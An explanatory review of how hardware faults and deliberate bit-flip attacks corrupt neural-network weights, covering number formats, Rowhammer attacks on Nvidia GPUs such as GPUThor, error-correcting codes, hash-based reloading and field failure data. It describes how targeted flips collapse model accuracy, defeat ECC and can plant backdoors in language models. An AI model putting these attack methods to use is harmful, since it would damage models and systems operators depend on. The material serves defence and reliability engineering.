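# Self-repair of damaged neural networks: detecting and restoring corrupted parameters

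## How a network's parameters are stored and what damage does to them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on a large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed while the network is in service. Self-repair methods detect when a hardware fault or tampering has changed some of the numbers, locate the changed ones, and get the network working properly again with little or no help from an operator.

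A network's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers, called activations, by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, usually after a simple non-linear step. The linear part is Y = XW, where X holds the activations and W the weights. Running a trained network on new input is called inference. An image classifier receives pixels at its first layer and gives a label at its last. A language model receives text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Most weights are used in every inference, so a wrong one keeps doing harm until it is repaired.

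### Two storage formats

Memory stores each weight as a short string of bits, and the damage from a flipped bit depends greatly on its position in the string.

To save memory, developers often quantise a finished model. They divide each weight by a scale factor shared across a group of weights, round the result, and store it as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127. The top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123. Flipping the last bit instead gives 4. With a scale factor of 0.001, the first flip turns a weight of 0.005 into −0.123 and the second turns it into 0.004. The scale factor normally maps the largest weight in the group to 127, so even the worst flip can't make a weight much larger in magnitude than the group's largest.

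Floating-point formats have no such limit. bfloat16, which is common in language models, works like scientific notation in base two, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, and seven for the digits (the mantissa). A weight of 0.01 is stored as the nearest bfloat16 value, about 0.01001. Its exponent bits are 01111000, or 120, and the format subtracts 127 from that to give a factor of 2⁻⁷. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 120 to 248 and the factor to 2¹²¹, so the weight becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶. If the last mantissa bit flips instead, the weight becomes 0.01007, a change of about 0.6%.

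Almost all weights of a trained network are smaller than 1 in size, and practically all of these have a top exponent bit of 0. In a format with eight exponent bits, such as float32, flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The next few multiplications can then exceed the largest number the format holds, which turns the network's output into infinities or the special value "not a number". Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, work through the same flip in float16, which has only five exponent bits. The factor there is 2¹⁶, still enough to turn 0.5 into 32,768.

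Experimental results match this arithmetic, although many concern errors during a calculation rather than errors in stored weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports the effect of flipping single bits while language models processed a prompt in float16. With the model Phi on a set of yes-or-no questions, flips of the top exponent bit left accuracy at 62.79%, while flips in other positions left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The study found that models recover best from errors in quantised integers, followed by float16, float32 and finally bfloat16, which ranks last because of its large exponent field. Float32 also has eight exponent bits, but they make up a quarter of the number rather than half, which may explain why it ranks higher. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern when faults were injected into the training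 of a 60-million-parameter model in bfloat16. Only faults in the exponent bits had a measurable effect, and faults in several of those bits ended the run in "not a number".

### Where damage comes from and how long it lasts

Cosmic radiation can flip bits in memory, and so can running a chip at too low a voltage to save power. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) name both as sources of random flips. Memory cells also wear out, and some are weak when they leave the factory. A faulty processor can compute a wrong value and write it over a correct one. A program with a bug may write into the model's memory, and an intruder with enough access can do so on purpose.

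Rowhammer is a hardware fault that can be triggered deliberately as an attack. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession makes charge leak from the neighboring rows until some of their bits flip. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to access. According to Guo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real memory in 2014.

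A flipped bit often goes unnoticed. All 256 patterns of an 8-bit integer are valid, so nothing marks −123 as wrong and the network keeps computing with it. Engineers call this silent data corruption, as opposed to an error that stops the program or raises an alarm. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) counts the two outcomes separately for errors in graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. Flips in bits 0 to 12, the low-order bits of the processor's 32-bit values, were almost harmless, and bits 30 and 31 were the most sensitive.

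The right repair depends on whether the damage lasts. A flipped bit in memory stays flipped until something rewrites it, and rewriting is enough because the cell still works. If the cell is defective, rewriting does not help, and the data has to move elsewhere. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026), a study of faults in a processor for neural networks, models a permanent fault as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. It models a transient error in a computation as a bit that flips for one random clock cycle. A transient error goes away by itself, and running the calculation again will normally give the right answer. During training, however, each step writes new weights, so a transient error can leave lasting damage in them.

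Much research on hardware errors leaves out stored weights. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of faults in language-model inference, covers only transient computation errors, on the grounds that error-correcting memory handles memory faults. This assumption is reasonable for accidental bit flips but much weaker for deliberate ones. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) had already noted that Rowhammer attacks can defeat error-correcting codes, and that phones and other small devices often have no effective integrity check.

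### Random flips and chosen ones

Large networks have a reputation for tolerating small changes in their weights, and the same 2019 paper gives an example. Rakin and colleagues stored the weights of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, as 8-bit integers and flipped 100 bits at random. The network's accuracy fell by less than 1%.

When Rakin and colleagues chose which bits to flip, 13 flips out of some 93 million bits lowered an 8-bit network's accuracy from 69.5% to 0.1%, the level of blind guessing. (Thirteen is the median of five runs, and the floating-point original scored 69.8%.) For the larger ResNet-50, 11 flips out of 204 million bits were enough. In tests on smaller networks, they found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips an attacker needed.

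Flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break the floating-point version of ResNet-18. So random damage to the integer version is mild partly because its weights are stored as integers. In a 16-bit floating-point format, one random flip in sixteen lands on a top exponent bit, so a hundred random flips would hit about six of them.

The 2019 result was for ResNet-18, which has about 12 million weights. Language models can have a thousand times as many, but the extra weights do not seem to provide enough redundancy to absorb even a few flips. In 2025, Guo and colleagues published tests of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. With weights in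 bfloat16, a single flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Guessing would have scored higher, so the damaged models had presumably stopped giving answers in the required form.

Models with integer weights held up slightly better. When the attacker could change only the 8-bit weights, one bit flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases, and the other three took between three and seven flips to reach their lowest accuracy. But a quantised model keeps some parameters, such as biases and normalisation weights, in floating point. When the attacker could change those too, one flip was again enough in every case.

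The figures should be read with some caution because each is the attacker's best result from three runs on 100 test questions, with complete access to the model. Guo and colleagues also altered values in a loaded model rather than flipping bits in physical memory, where an attacker cannot choose any cell at will. However, the flips found with MMLU also damaged performance on other tasks, reducing two models' accuracy to zero on SST-2 and on a set of school mathematics problems, and cutting it by about half on easy science questions.

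Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the weight within the range of its own layer, so a simple check for absurdly large values, which would catch the 10³⁶ in the earlier example, would miss all of them. The effect depends on the kind of flip as well as the number. They cite an earlier attack that flipped only sign bits, in which 500 flips left a small Qwen model at 94% on SST-2.

Random flips can also hit a critical bit, though rarely. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, each time flipping a different random set of about three in every 10,000 weight bits. Each trial involved well over 100,000 flips, but most left the model close to normal. In 26 trials, or 5.2%, the model's perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a value of 100 is equivalent to choosing among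 100 equally likely continuations.) Liu and Chen then examined some of the bad trials and found single flips that reproduced the collapse on their own.

A weight that is wrong by ΔW changes the layer's output by x · ΔW, where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. In the layer that Liu and Chen examined, most activations lay between −0.2 and 0.2, but one channel reached about 6, and all the fatal flips they traced were in weights attached to that channel. At that activation, the same weight error changes the output at least thirty times as much as it does at most others. Random flips mostly hit weights attached to channels with small activations, so their average effect is a poor guide to the risk in a system that people depend on.

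Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make bolder claims in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* They report that a single bit flip in a model file can make a model produce malicious text, and that they induced such flips over a network connection in about half a minute. This evidence is hard to rely on. The text attributes a figure to the output layer that the paper's table gives for a different part of the network. The attack also reportedly worked at a few hundred memory accesses a second, whereas Rowhammer normally takes thousands between two memory refreshes, which are a small fraction of a second apart.

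### Detection, localisation and restoration

Repair has three steps. Detection shows that the parameters have changed, localisation finds where, and restoration puts back a usable value. A checksum is a short number computed from a block of weights. It almost always changes when the block does, so it can be used for detection. A test vector, which is a fixed input whose correct output is on record, can also be used.

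Detecting, locating and restoring a corrupted bit require very different amounts of information. ResNet-18 in 8-bit form has 93,516,096 weight bits. Suppose that at most one of them has flipped. One extra bit, recording whether the number of ones is odd or even, is enough to detect the flip. Locating it takes at least 27 extra bits, because the check data must distinguish 93,516,097 possibilities (no flip, or a flip in any one position), which is more than 2²⁶ (about 67 million) but less than 2²⁷ (about 134 million). Restoring the located bit needs no further information, because a bit has only two values and the correct one is the other value.

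A small amount of check data is not enough to repair many flipped bits or the loss of a whole block. Detecting that a block of 512 weights is bad does not reveal their original values. Those must come from a copy, from much larger check data, from some regularity in the remaining weights, or from the network itself, and the source must be undamaged.

Damaged parameters can be repaired exactly or functionally. Exact restoration recovers the original values bit for bit, so an integer that was 5 becomes 5 again, and a checksum can confirm this if it is itself undamaged. Functional repair uses different values that still make the network behave usefully. If damage has changed the 5 to −123 and a repair program replaces it with 0, the weight is off by 5 steps instead of 128, and the network may well perform as it did before the damage.

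Only tests can show whether it does, and tests cover only some inputs. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) measures a repair by how many correct answers a damaged model regains on 200 held-out problems. This measure is sensible after an accident but less reassuring after an attack, because a single flip can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Liu and Chen cite a demonstration of this. A model with such a flip could pass every ordinary test, and so could a repaired model in which the flip survived.

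### Tolerance, and another meaning of self-repair

A damaged network can also keep working without repair, which engineers call fault tolerance. Research on it predates the networks now in use. Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets*, built fault-tolerant networks by duplicating the hidden units, which sit between input and output. Because the next layer adds up its inputs, healthy copies can outweigh a broken one.

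A simplified case shows how many copies of a unit are needed to tolerate one fault. Suppose one hidden unit decides the answer by sending +1 or −1, and the right signal is +1. If there are two copies and one is stuck at −1, the sum is 0 and the answer is lost. Adding a third copy brings the sum to +1, which gives the right answer. Phatak and Koren derived a lower bound for the general case: complete protection against all possible single faults requires at least threefold redundancy. For a model with billions of weights, which is already expensive to run, that would triple its size.

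Liu and Chen make language models tolerate bit flips with less overhead by rotating the activations before each linear layer and rotating the weights to match. If Q is a rotation matrix, then XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), so the layer's output is unchanged apart from rounding. But the rotation spreads the one very large activation over many channels, so the error from a flipped bit is no longer multiplied by 6. They saw no collapse in 1,000 trials with random flips in the models tested, and reproducing one of the known single-bit failures took thousands of bit changes. The method needed up to 0.6% more storage and, on an Nvidia H200 processor, took between 5% and 14% longer to process a prompt.

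Both methods leave the wrong bit in place, so errors accumulate with further flips and eventually exceed what the network can tolerate. Developers also cannot count on training to protect a network against flips chosen by an attacker. Rakin and colleagues included a one-bit flip in each training batch, but the network became no more robust. The attacker could always find other bits to flip among the 93 million available. The border between tolerance and repair is not sharp. In *Trellis codes, receptive fields, and fault tolerant, self-repairing neural networks*, Petsche and Dickinson (1990) described a network that could tolerate the failure of some neurons but could also learn, changing its connection weights so that spare neurons took over from dead ones. This was functional repair, because the network regained its function although the failed neurons remained dead.

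Recent research on language models uses "self-repair" in a different sense. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often switch off one component to see what changes. A common target is an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Less may change than they expect, because later layers make up for part of the loss. Some call this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in model families of several kinds and sizes. The repair was imperfect, since it did not fully restore the head's original effect, and it varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, sometimes overcompensating.

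Part of a model's ability to compensate for a disabled attention head has been traced to its last normalisation step, which rescales the internal signal to a standard size, so the remaining contributions count for more when one is missing. Another part has been traced to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's signal and cancel less of it when the head is off.

When a network compensates for an attention head that a researcher has switched off, its weights don't change. The head stays off, and the existing weights produce the compensation anew in each inference. An engineer might count this as a mild form of fault tolerance, but it is little reassurance about corrupted memory, because a switched-off head contributes nothing or something neutral, while a corrupted weight may contribute 10³⁶.

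## Error-correcting memory on Nvidia GPUs and the GPUThor attack

The usual protection against flipped bits is error-correcting memory, or ECC memory, which is built into the hardware and works the same way for any data. It stores a few check bits beside each small block of data. When a program reads the block, a circuit compares the data with the check bits and, if one bit is wrong, corrects it before passing the data on. The repair is exact, so the network computes with its original weights. ECC memory works only while errors are rare, because it cannot correct two wrong bits in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that flips enough bits to get past this protection.

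### How a code finds and corrects a wrong bit

Richard Hamming published the basic error-correcting method in 1950. It builds on the parity check, which uses one extra bit to record whether a group of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. This reveals a single flipped bit but not its position. Hamming's code uses several parity checks over overlapping groups of bits, and the combination of failed checks gives the position.

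The version called Hamming(7,4) protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven bits from 1 to 7, use bits 1, 2 and 4 as check bits, and put the data in bits 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit takes whichever value gives its group an even number of ones:

- Check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Each position is a sum of one or more of the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and its bit belongs to the groups of the checks with those numbers. Six is 4 + 2, so bit 6 belongs only to the groups of checks 4 and 2. If it flips, those two checks fail, and adding their numbers gives the position of the wrong bit.

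For example, a 4-bit weight of 5 is 0101 in binary and becomes 0100101 with its check bits. An eighth bit, the overall parity bit, makes the number of ones in the whole word even. The first seven bits contain three ones, so the eighth is 1.

| Bits that flip | Word in memory | Failed checks | Ones in the word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0100101 1 | None | 4 (even) | The weight reads as 5 |
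| 6 | 0100111 1 | 2 and 4 | 5 (odd) | The circuit flips bit 6 back, and the weight reads as 5 |
| 3 and 6 | 0110111 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 (even) | The circuit reports an error that it cannot correct |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0110110 1 | 2 | 5 (odd) | The circuit flips bit 2, and the weight reads as 14 |

After two flips, the failed checks point to bit 5, which is correct. The even total rules out a single error, so the circuit leaves bit 5 alone and raises an alarm. Three flips produce the same pattern as a single flip in bit 2. The circuit therefore "corrects" bit 2, leaving the weight at 14 instead of 5, and the memory records a successful repair.

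Engineers call such a code SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection". Larger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. Memory commonly uses 8 check bits for 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. Seven of the check bits are used to locate a flipped bit. They can distinguish 128 cases, which is enough for "no error" plus 71 positions (the 64 data bits and the seven check bits), whereas six could distinguish only 64. The eighth is the overall parity bit. Since the 72-bit word leaves many position numbers unused, some triple errors point to a position that doesn't exist and are detected, but the others still lead to a wrong correction.

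### Scrubbing and the build-up of errors

A single wrong bit does no harm in SECDED memory until a second one appears in the same word. Some systems correct the data they send to the processor but leave the wrong bit in memory, so reading a word does not always remove the error. A model also seldom reads some of its weights, such as those for rare tokens. Many systems therefore scrub their memory by reading every word at regular intervals, correcting single errors and writing the result back.

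Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two scrubs, independently of the others. A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, and the chance that both bits of a given pair flip is 10⁻¹², so about 2.6 in every billion words would contain two or more errors. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters fills 8.75 billion words. About 630,000 of them would contain one error, which the memory can correct, and about 22 would contain two or more.

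The chance of a double error grows with the square of the time between scrubs. If the system waited ten times as long between scrubs, about 2,200 words would be beyond correction. Ten scrubs over the same period would leave about 220 in all. The circuit would detect nearly all of these words, but the system would have to recover their values another way, for instance by reloading a clean copy. In *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019) consider much heavier damage. They note that weights collect more flips the longer they stay in memory, and they treat one flip per 1,000 bits as a rate that weights can easily reach. At that rate, about one word in 400 would hold two or more errors.

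These figures hold only if errors are independent. A failing memory chip can corrupt several bits in the same word at once, and scrubbing more often won't help with that. A Rowhammer attacker can also raise the error rate, so it no longer depends on the hardware alone.

### Rowhammer reaches GPU memory

For about a decade, Rowhammer research dealt mainly with the main memory of ordinary processors. Nvidia's GPUs have their own memory. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR6, and data-centre cards such as the A100 use stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a separate GPU card, an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 and ECC switched off. It found eight flips in four banks, which are sections of a memory chip.

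Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3) with weights in 16-bit floating point. Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a model, and one flip in the top exponent bit of a weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. These flips happened in physical memory, unlike those that Guo and colleagues tested. The attacker only needed to be able to run programs on the victim's GPU, without special privileges, as customers can in clouds where they take turns on one card. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

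Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising owners to switch on ECC. Some had reason to leave it off, because ECC on GDDR6 cards takes up 6.25% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%, according to Lin and colleagues in the GPUThor paper. Some newer cards also have on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chips themselves. Hopper and Blackwell cards that support this feature turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

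Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in spring 2026. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* attributes them to three teams working independently. The attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. By corrupting a page table, an ordinary program could access memory outside its own area, including the host computer's main memory. An attacker with that access can overwrite any weight on the machine directly.

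TechRadar reports an average of 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while the comparison in the GPUThor paper lists 94.8. It also lists 5.6 for GPUBreach, 2.2 for GeForge and 2.0 for GPUHammer.

Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow these attacks, but Lin and colleagues maintain that it was enough to block them all. The arithmetic supports Lin and colleagues. If 94.8 flips were scattered at random over each bank of the A6000, only about one bank in 1,900 would have two flips in the same 16-byte block. The card has 384 banks, so an attacker who hammered all of them would probably not get any double errors.

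### What GPUThor did with ECC off and on

GPUThor hammers memory far more intensively than the earlier attacks. Lin and colleagues tried it on four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards, in four banks of each. The table gives their counts with ECC off. Its last column is a rough estimate of how many double errors would occur if each card's average number of flips per bank fell at random on 16-byte blocks.

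| Card | Flips per GB | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Two-flip blocks expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 266 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 49 |

The double errors total 387, not far above the roughly 335 expected by chance. GPUThor therefore seems to overwhelm ECC mostly through the number of flips it causes, without needing them to cluster. Because the number of double errors grows with the square of the flip rate, the increase from two flips per bank to thousands made double errors, once nearly impossible, a regular occurrence.

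The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly presents the 387 double and two triple errors as results with ECC on. It also wrongly claims that the attack took over the host computer on all four cards with ECC enabled. The researchers could test only the A6000 with ECC on, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it.

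On that card they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it miscorrected. As in the worked example, the circuit handled the three flips as a single error and flipped a fourth bit that had been correct. Detected errors occurred about once an hour, twice the rate implied by The Next Web's report of a reset every two hours. Lin and colleagues estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000, but they extrapolated this from the results with ECC off.

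A detected error on these cards ends every program running on the GPU, which then needs a reset. If a cloud operator needs 0.3 hours to bring a machine back, as Lin and colleagues assume, a continuous attack would cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day. The A6000 can replace a damaged memory row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. Within 18 hours one bank had its ninth uncorrectable error, and the card marked itself as defective.

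Detection also comes too late to stop programs from using the bad data. Programs on the GPU could keep reading the damaged block for about 10 milliseconds after the error. By then the circuit had often added to the damage with a wrong correction, so the damaged blocks contained 2 to 13 wrong bits, about five on average.

The researchers gained full control of the host computer with both kinds of error. The miscorrected triple error worked even with the IOMMU on. (The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.) The detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, and only 26 of the 94 were suitable. Preparing the attack took about four days on a machine with no other users.

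Lin and colleagues did not test how such errors affect a model on a protected card. A miscorrected block holds 16 8-bit weights, and up to four of them could be wrong. The card would log this as one more corrected error, so the operator would have no reason to reload the model. An attacker with full control of the host is a greater threat, because they can rewrite the weights and any copies or checksums on the same machine.

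Nvidia keeps the details of its error-correcting code secret. From the pattern of errors, Lin and colleagues infer that each 16-byte block (128 data bits) has a SECDED code with 8 check bits. This cannot be quite right, because 8 check bits can give complete SECDED protection to at most 120 data bits, and 128 would need 9. Either the cards miss some double errors, or the check bits of neighbouring blocks are combined in a way the tests did not reveal.

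### Data-centre cards and Nvidia's advice

Lin and colleagues also ran GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in each of several other cards and found no flips. These included the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2, the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, and several cards with GDDR6, among them the A10, L4 and L40. The result is encouraging but does not establish that the cards are safe, because the researchers suggest that their memory may contain different defences, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat. Attacks on the A6000 went from producing 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year, with no change in the card.

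GPUThor infers a threat to the A100 without having tested it. It argues that the A100 also relies on SECDED-level correction, so a triple flip would get through and an attacker could exploit it. This reasoning is sound, but nobody in this line of work has yet shown a single Rowhammer flip on an A100, let alone three in one block. The A100 can also confine a detected error to the program it affects, which would make it harder to crash other customers' work. The case for a threat to newer memory with on-die ECC, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, rests on an analogy with DDR5, the current main memory of ordinary computers, where researchers have already got multi-bit flips past on-die ECC.

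Nvidia issued a new security notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing resources for research, summarises it in an advisory to its members. Nvidia still recommends switching on ECC but now advises owners to combine it with the IOMMU. It also recommends using data-centre products where owners need higher assurance, reviewing who shares a GPU with whom, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG also warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update cannot fully fix the problem. Its summary gives no flip counts, so it cannot be used to check those in the press.

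Monitoring error counts should help detect an attack, because an attacker trying to cause a double error will normally cause many single errors first, but Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. They consider two other defences more promising: stronger codes such as Chipkill, which can survive the failure of a whole memory chip, and memory that counts how often each row is read. Stronger codes use more space and bandwidth, and the row counters would have to be built into the memory hardware.

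### Storing the check bits inside the weights

Ordinary ECC needs space for its check bits, which is a problem on small devices. Guan and colleagues developed in-place zero-space ECC, which stores the check bits in the weights of image classifiers without using extra memory. It works because few weights in a trained network use the full 8-bit range. In all nine networks they examined, more than 99% of the weights were smaller than 64 in magnitude.

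In an 8-bit integer between −64 and 63, the top two bits are always equal. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. The second bit is redundant, so a check bit can replace it. When the processor reads the weight, the circuit first uses the check bits to correct any error and then restores the second bit by copying the first.

The method works on blocks of eight weights, or 64 bits. Seven of the weights must lie between −64 and 63, which frees one bit in each for error checking, while the eighth can have any value. The seven check bits are exactly enough for SECDED on the remaining 57 data bits. The protection is the same as in the usual 72-bit word for one or two errors, but slightly worse for three. Every position number the check bits can encode matches a bit in the block, so every triple error leads to a wrong correction, whereas some triple errors in the 72-bit word are detected.

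Large weights are rare but can occur anywhere in a block, so Guan and colleagues retrained each network to keep large weights only in the eighth place. After every training step, they reset any weight in the first seven places that was above 63 to 63, and any below −64 to −64. The first round of resets lowered the accuracy of SqueezeNet, a small network for mobile devices, from 57.01% in ordinary 8-bit form to 11.54%. After about four passes through the training data, it recovered to 57.11%. VGG16 needed 20 passes and ended at 71.50%, compared with 71.51% before.

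Guan and colleagues then injected faults into VGG16, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet and found that the method consistently protected them about as well as ordinary ECC. It needs small changes to the wiring of the error-correcting circuit, so owners of existing GPUs can't simply install it. It would also be no stronger than ordinary SECDED against an attack like GPUThor.

The study covers only 8-bit weights, but bfloat16 has a similar spare bit, because its top exponent bit is 0 in practically every weight. Eight bfloat16 weights fill 128 bits. Using the spare bit in each as a check bit would leave 120 data bits, the most that eight check bits can fully protect. Each read would also reset the top exponent bit, the most dangerous bit in the format, to 0. The few weights with a magnitude of 2 or more need that bit, so they would have to be stored some other way.

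## Clean copies and replicas in large AI clusters

When a memory block contains more wrong bits than its check bits can correct, operators of large AI clusters usually restore the original values from a clean copy, a stored version of the weights known to be undamaged. Reloading it restores the weights exactly, however many were wrong. But someone has to notice the damage first, and reloading a faulty copy would spread its errors.

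### Hashing and reloading

An operator can check weights with a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, turns data of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the data gives a completely different result. The standard repair has four steps:

1. A program computes the hash of the weights in a server's memory.
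2. It compares the result with a trusted value, which the operator keeps on another machine.
3. If the two differ, the operator takes the server out of service and tests its hardware.
4. A healthy server loads the clean copy, and the program hashes the weights again before the server starts work.

The trusted hash must be computed from the weights in the form the server holds in memory. Many servers quantise a model or split it across several GPUs while loading it, so the hash of the original file would not match. The operator therefore needs a separate hash for each piece, computed right after loading a verified file. Hashing small blocks also shows where the damage is, so the server can reload only the blocks whose hashes don't match.

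A model with 70 billion weights in bfloat16 takes up 140 GB, so reloading it at 5 GB per second takes 28 seconds. Slow detection can do more harm than this delay. If a program hashes the weights once an hour, damage goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, and a server that answers ten requests a second sends out 18,000 answers in that time. Hashing every minute would reduce this to about 300, but the program would have to read all 140 GB each time.

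The 28 seconds also leave out the time needed to deal with the hardware. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) describe a memory error on an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU that ended a user's job within 11 seconds. The machine did not accept another job for about 19 hours. An operator with a spare machine could have reloaded the weights there and avoided most of the wait.

### How often training runs stop

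The best public figures on hardware faults come from training, where thousands of GPUs work in sync and one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. The run stopped 466 times, and 419 of the stops were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, GPU memory 72 and silent data corruption six. (The report gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.) Automatic systems handled nearly all the stops, and only three required significant manual work.

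*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta, listing 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory was now the largest cause, with 155 interruptions. Those caused by faulty GPU computation had fallen to 50, partly because Meta was isolating malfunctioning GPUs faster. Silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37.

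The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds the usual eight GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. The smaller job's rate per server would produce one about every 50 minutes, so their figure implies that each server fails more often in the larger cluster.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, with no clear error signal, in three months of training on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance. That would be a failure every three minutes, yet the same run reportedly spent 97% of its time on useful training. The counts probably include many other jobs, which makes them harder to use.

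### Memory errors in the field

Cui and colleagues studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 608 H100 GPUs and 448 A100s, the previous generation. They found one uncorrectable memory error per 283,271 hours of operation on an A100 (about 32 years) and one per 88,768 hours on an H100 (about ten years). At the H100 rate, a fleet of 10,000 would have an error roughly every nine hours.

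Much of the difference comes from memory size, because the H100s have 96 GB each and the A100s have 40 GB. The H100s also had 24% less time between errors per gigabyte, but this difference could be due to chance, since there were only 24 errors on the H100s and 34 on the A100s. Nvidia's driver counts repeated single-bit errors at one location as uncorrectable. These made up 33 of the 34 errors on the A100s but only seven of the 24 on the H100s, so the gap is much wider for double-bit errors. The H100s were part of a combined unit with an ordinary processor, and separate H100 cards may behave differently.

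Fault rates also vary widely between installations. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares three supercomputers with 10,693 GPUs in all, most of them A100s. Double-bit errors per GPU were more than 2,500 times as frequent on one of them, Polaris, as on another, Delta. Most of this gap comes from bursts of errors. Polaris had 39,837 errors in 44 events, while Delta had nine errors in two events. Counted by events, the rate on Polaris was about 11 times that on Delta.

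Single-bit errors came in bursts too. Delta logged 173,936 of them in just over a year, including 112,656 on one day in August 2023, and only about 5% of its GPUs had any. Calculations that assume independent flips, like the one for scrubbing in the previous section, therefore underestimate how often two errors occur in the same word.

Bursts of corrected errors can serve as a warning. On Perlmutter, the largest of the three machines, 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, usually on the same day. An operator could move a model off a GPU when its count of corrected errors starts to rise. Permanently blacklisting those GPUs would be less useful, because most of the affected GPUs on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks.

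### Silent data corruption

Error-correcting memory can't detect a wrong value that a processor computes and then stores correctly. In *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable*, Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. Meta doesn't say what period either figure covers, so neither can be converted into a failure rate.

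Figures for whole training runs are easier to interpret. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. The six cases in the Llama 3 run average one every nine days. The two rates are closer than one might expect from different hardware, but both depend on what the engineers noticed. SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, also raises the difficulty of measuring silent errors on its blog.

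At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion in the model, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tests, but a smaller jump would have been much harder to find.

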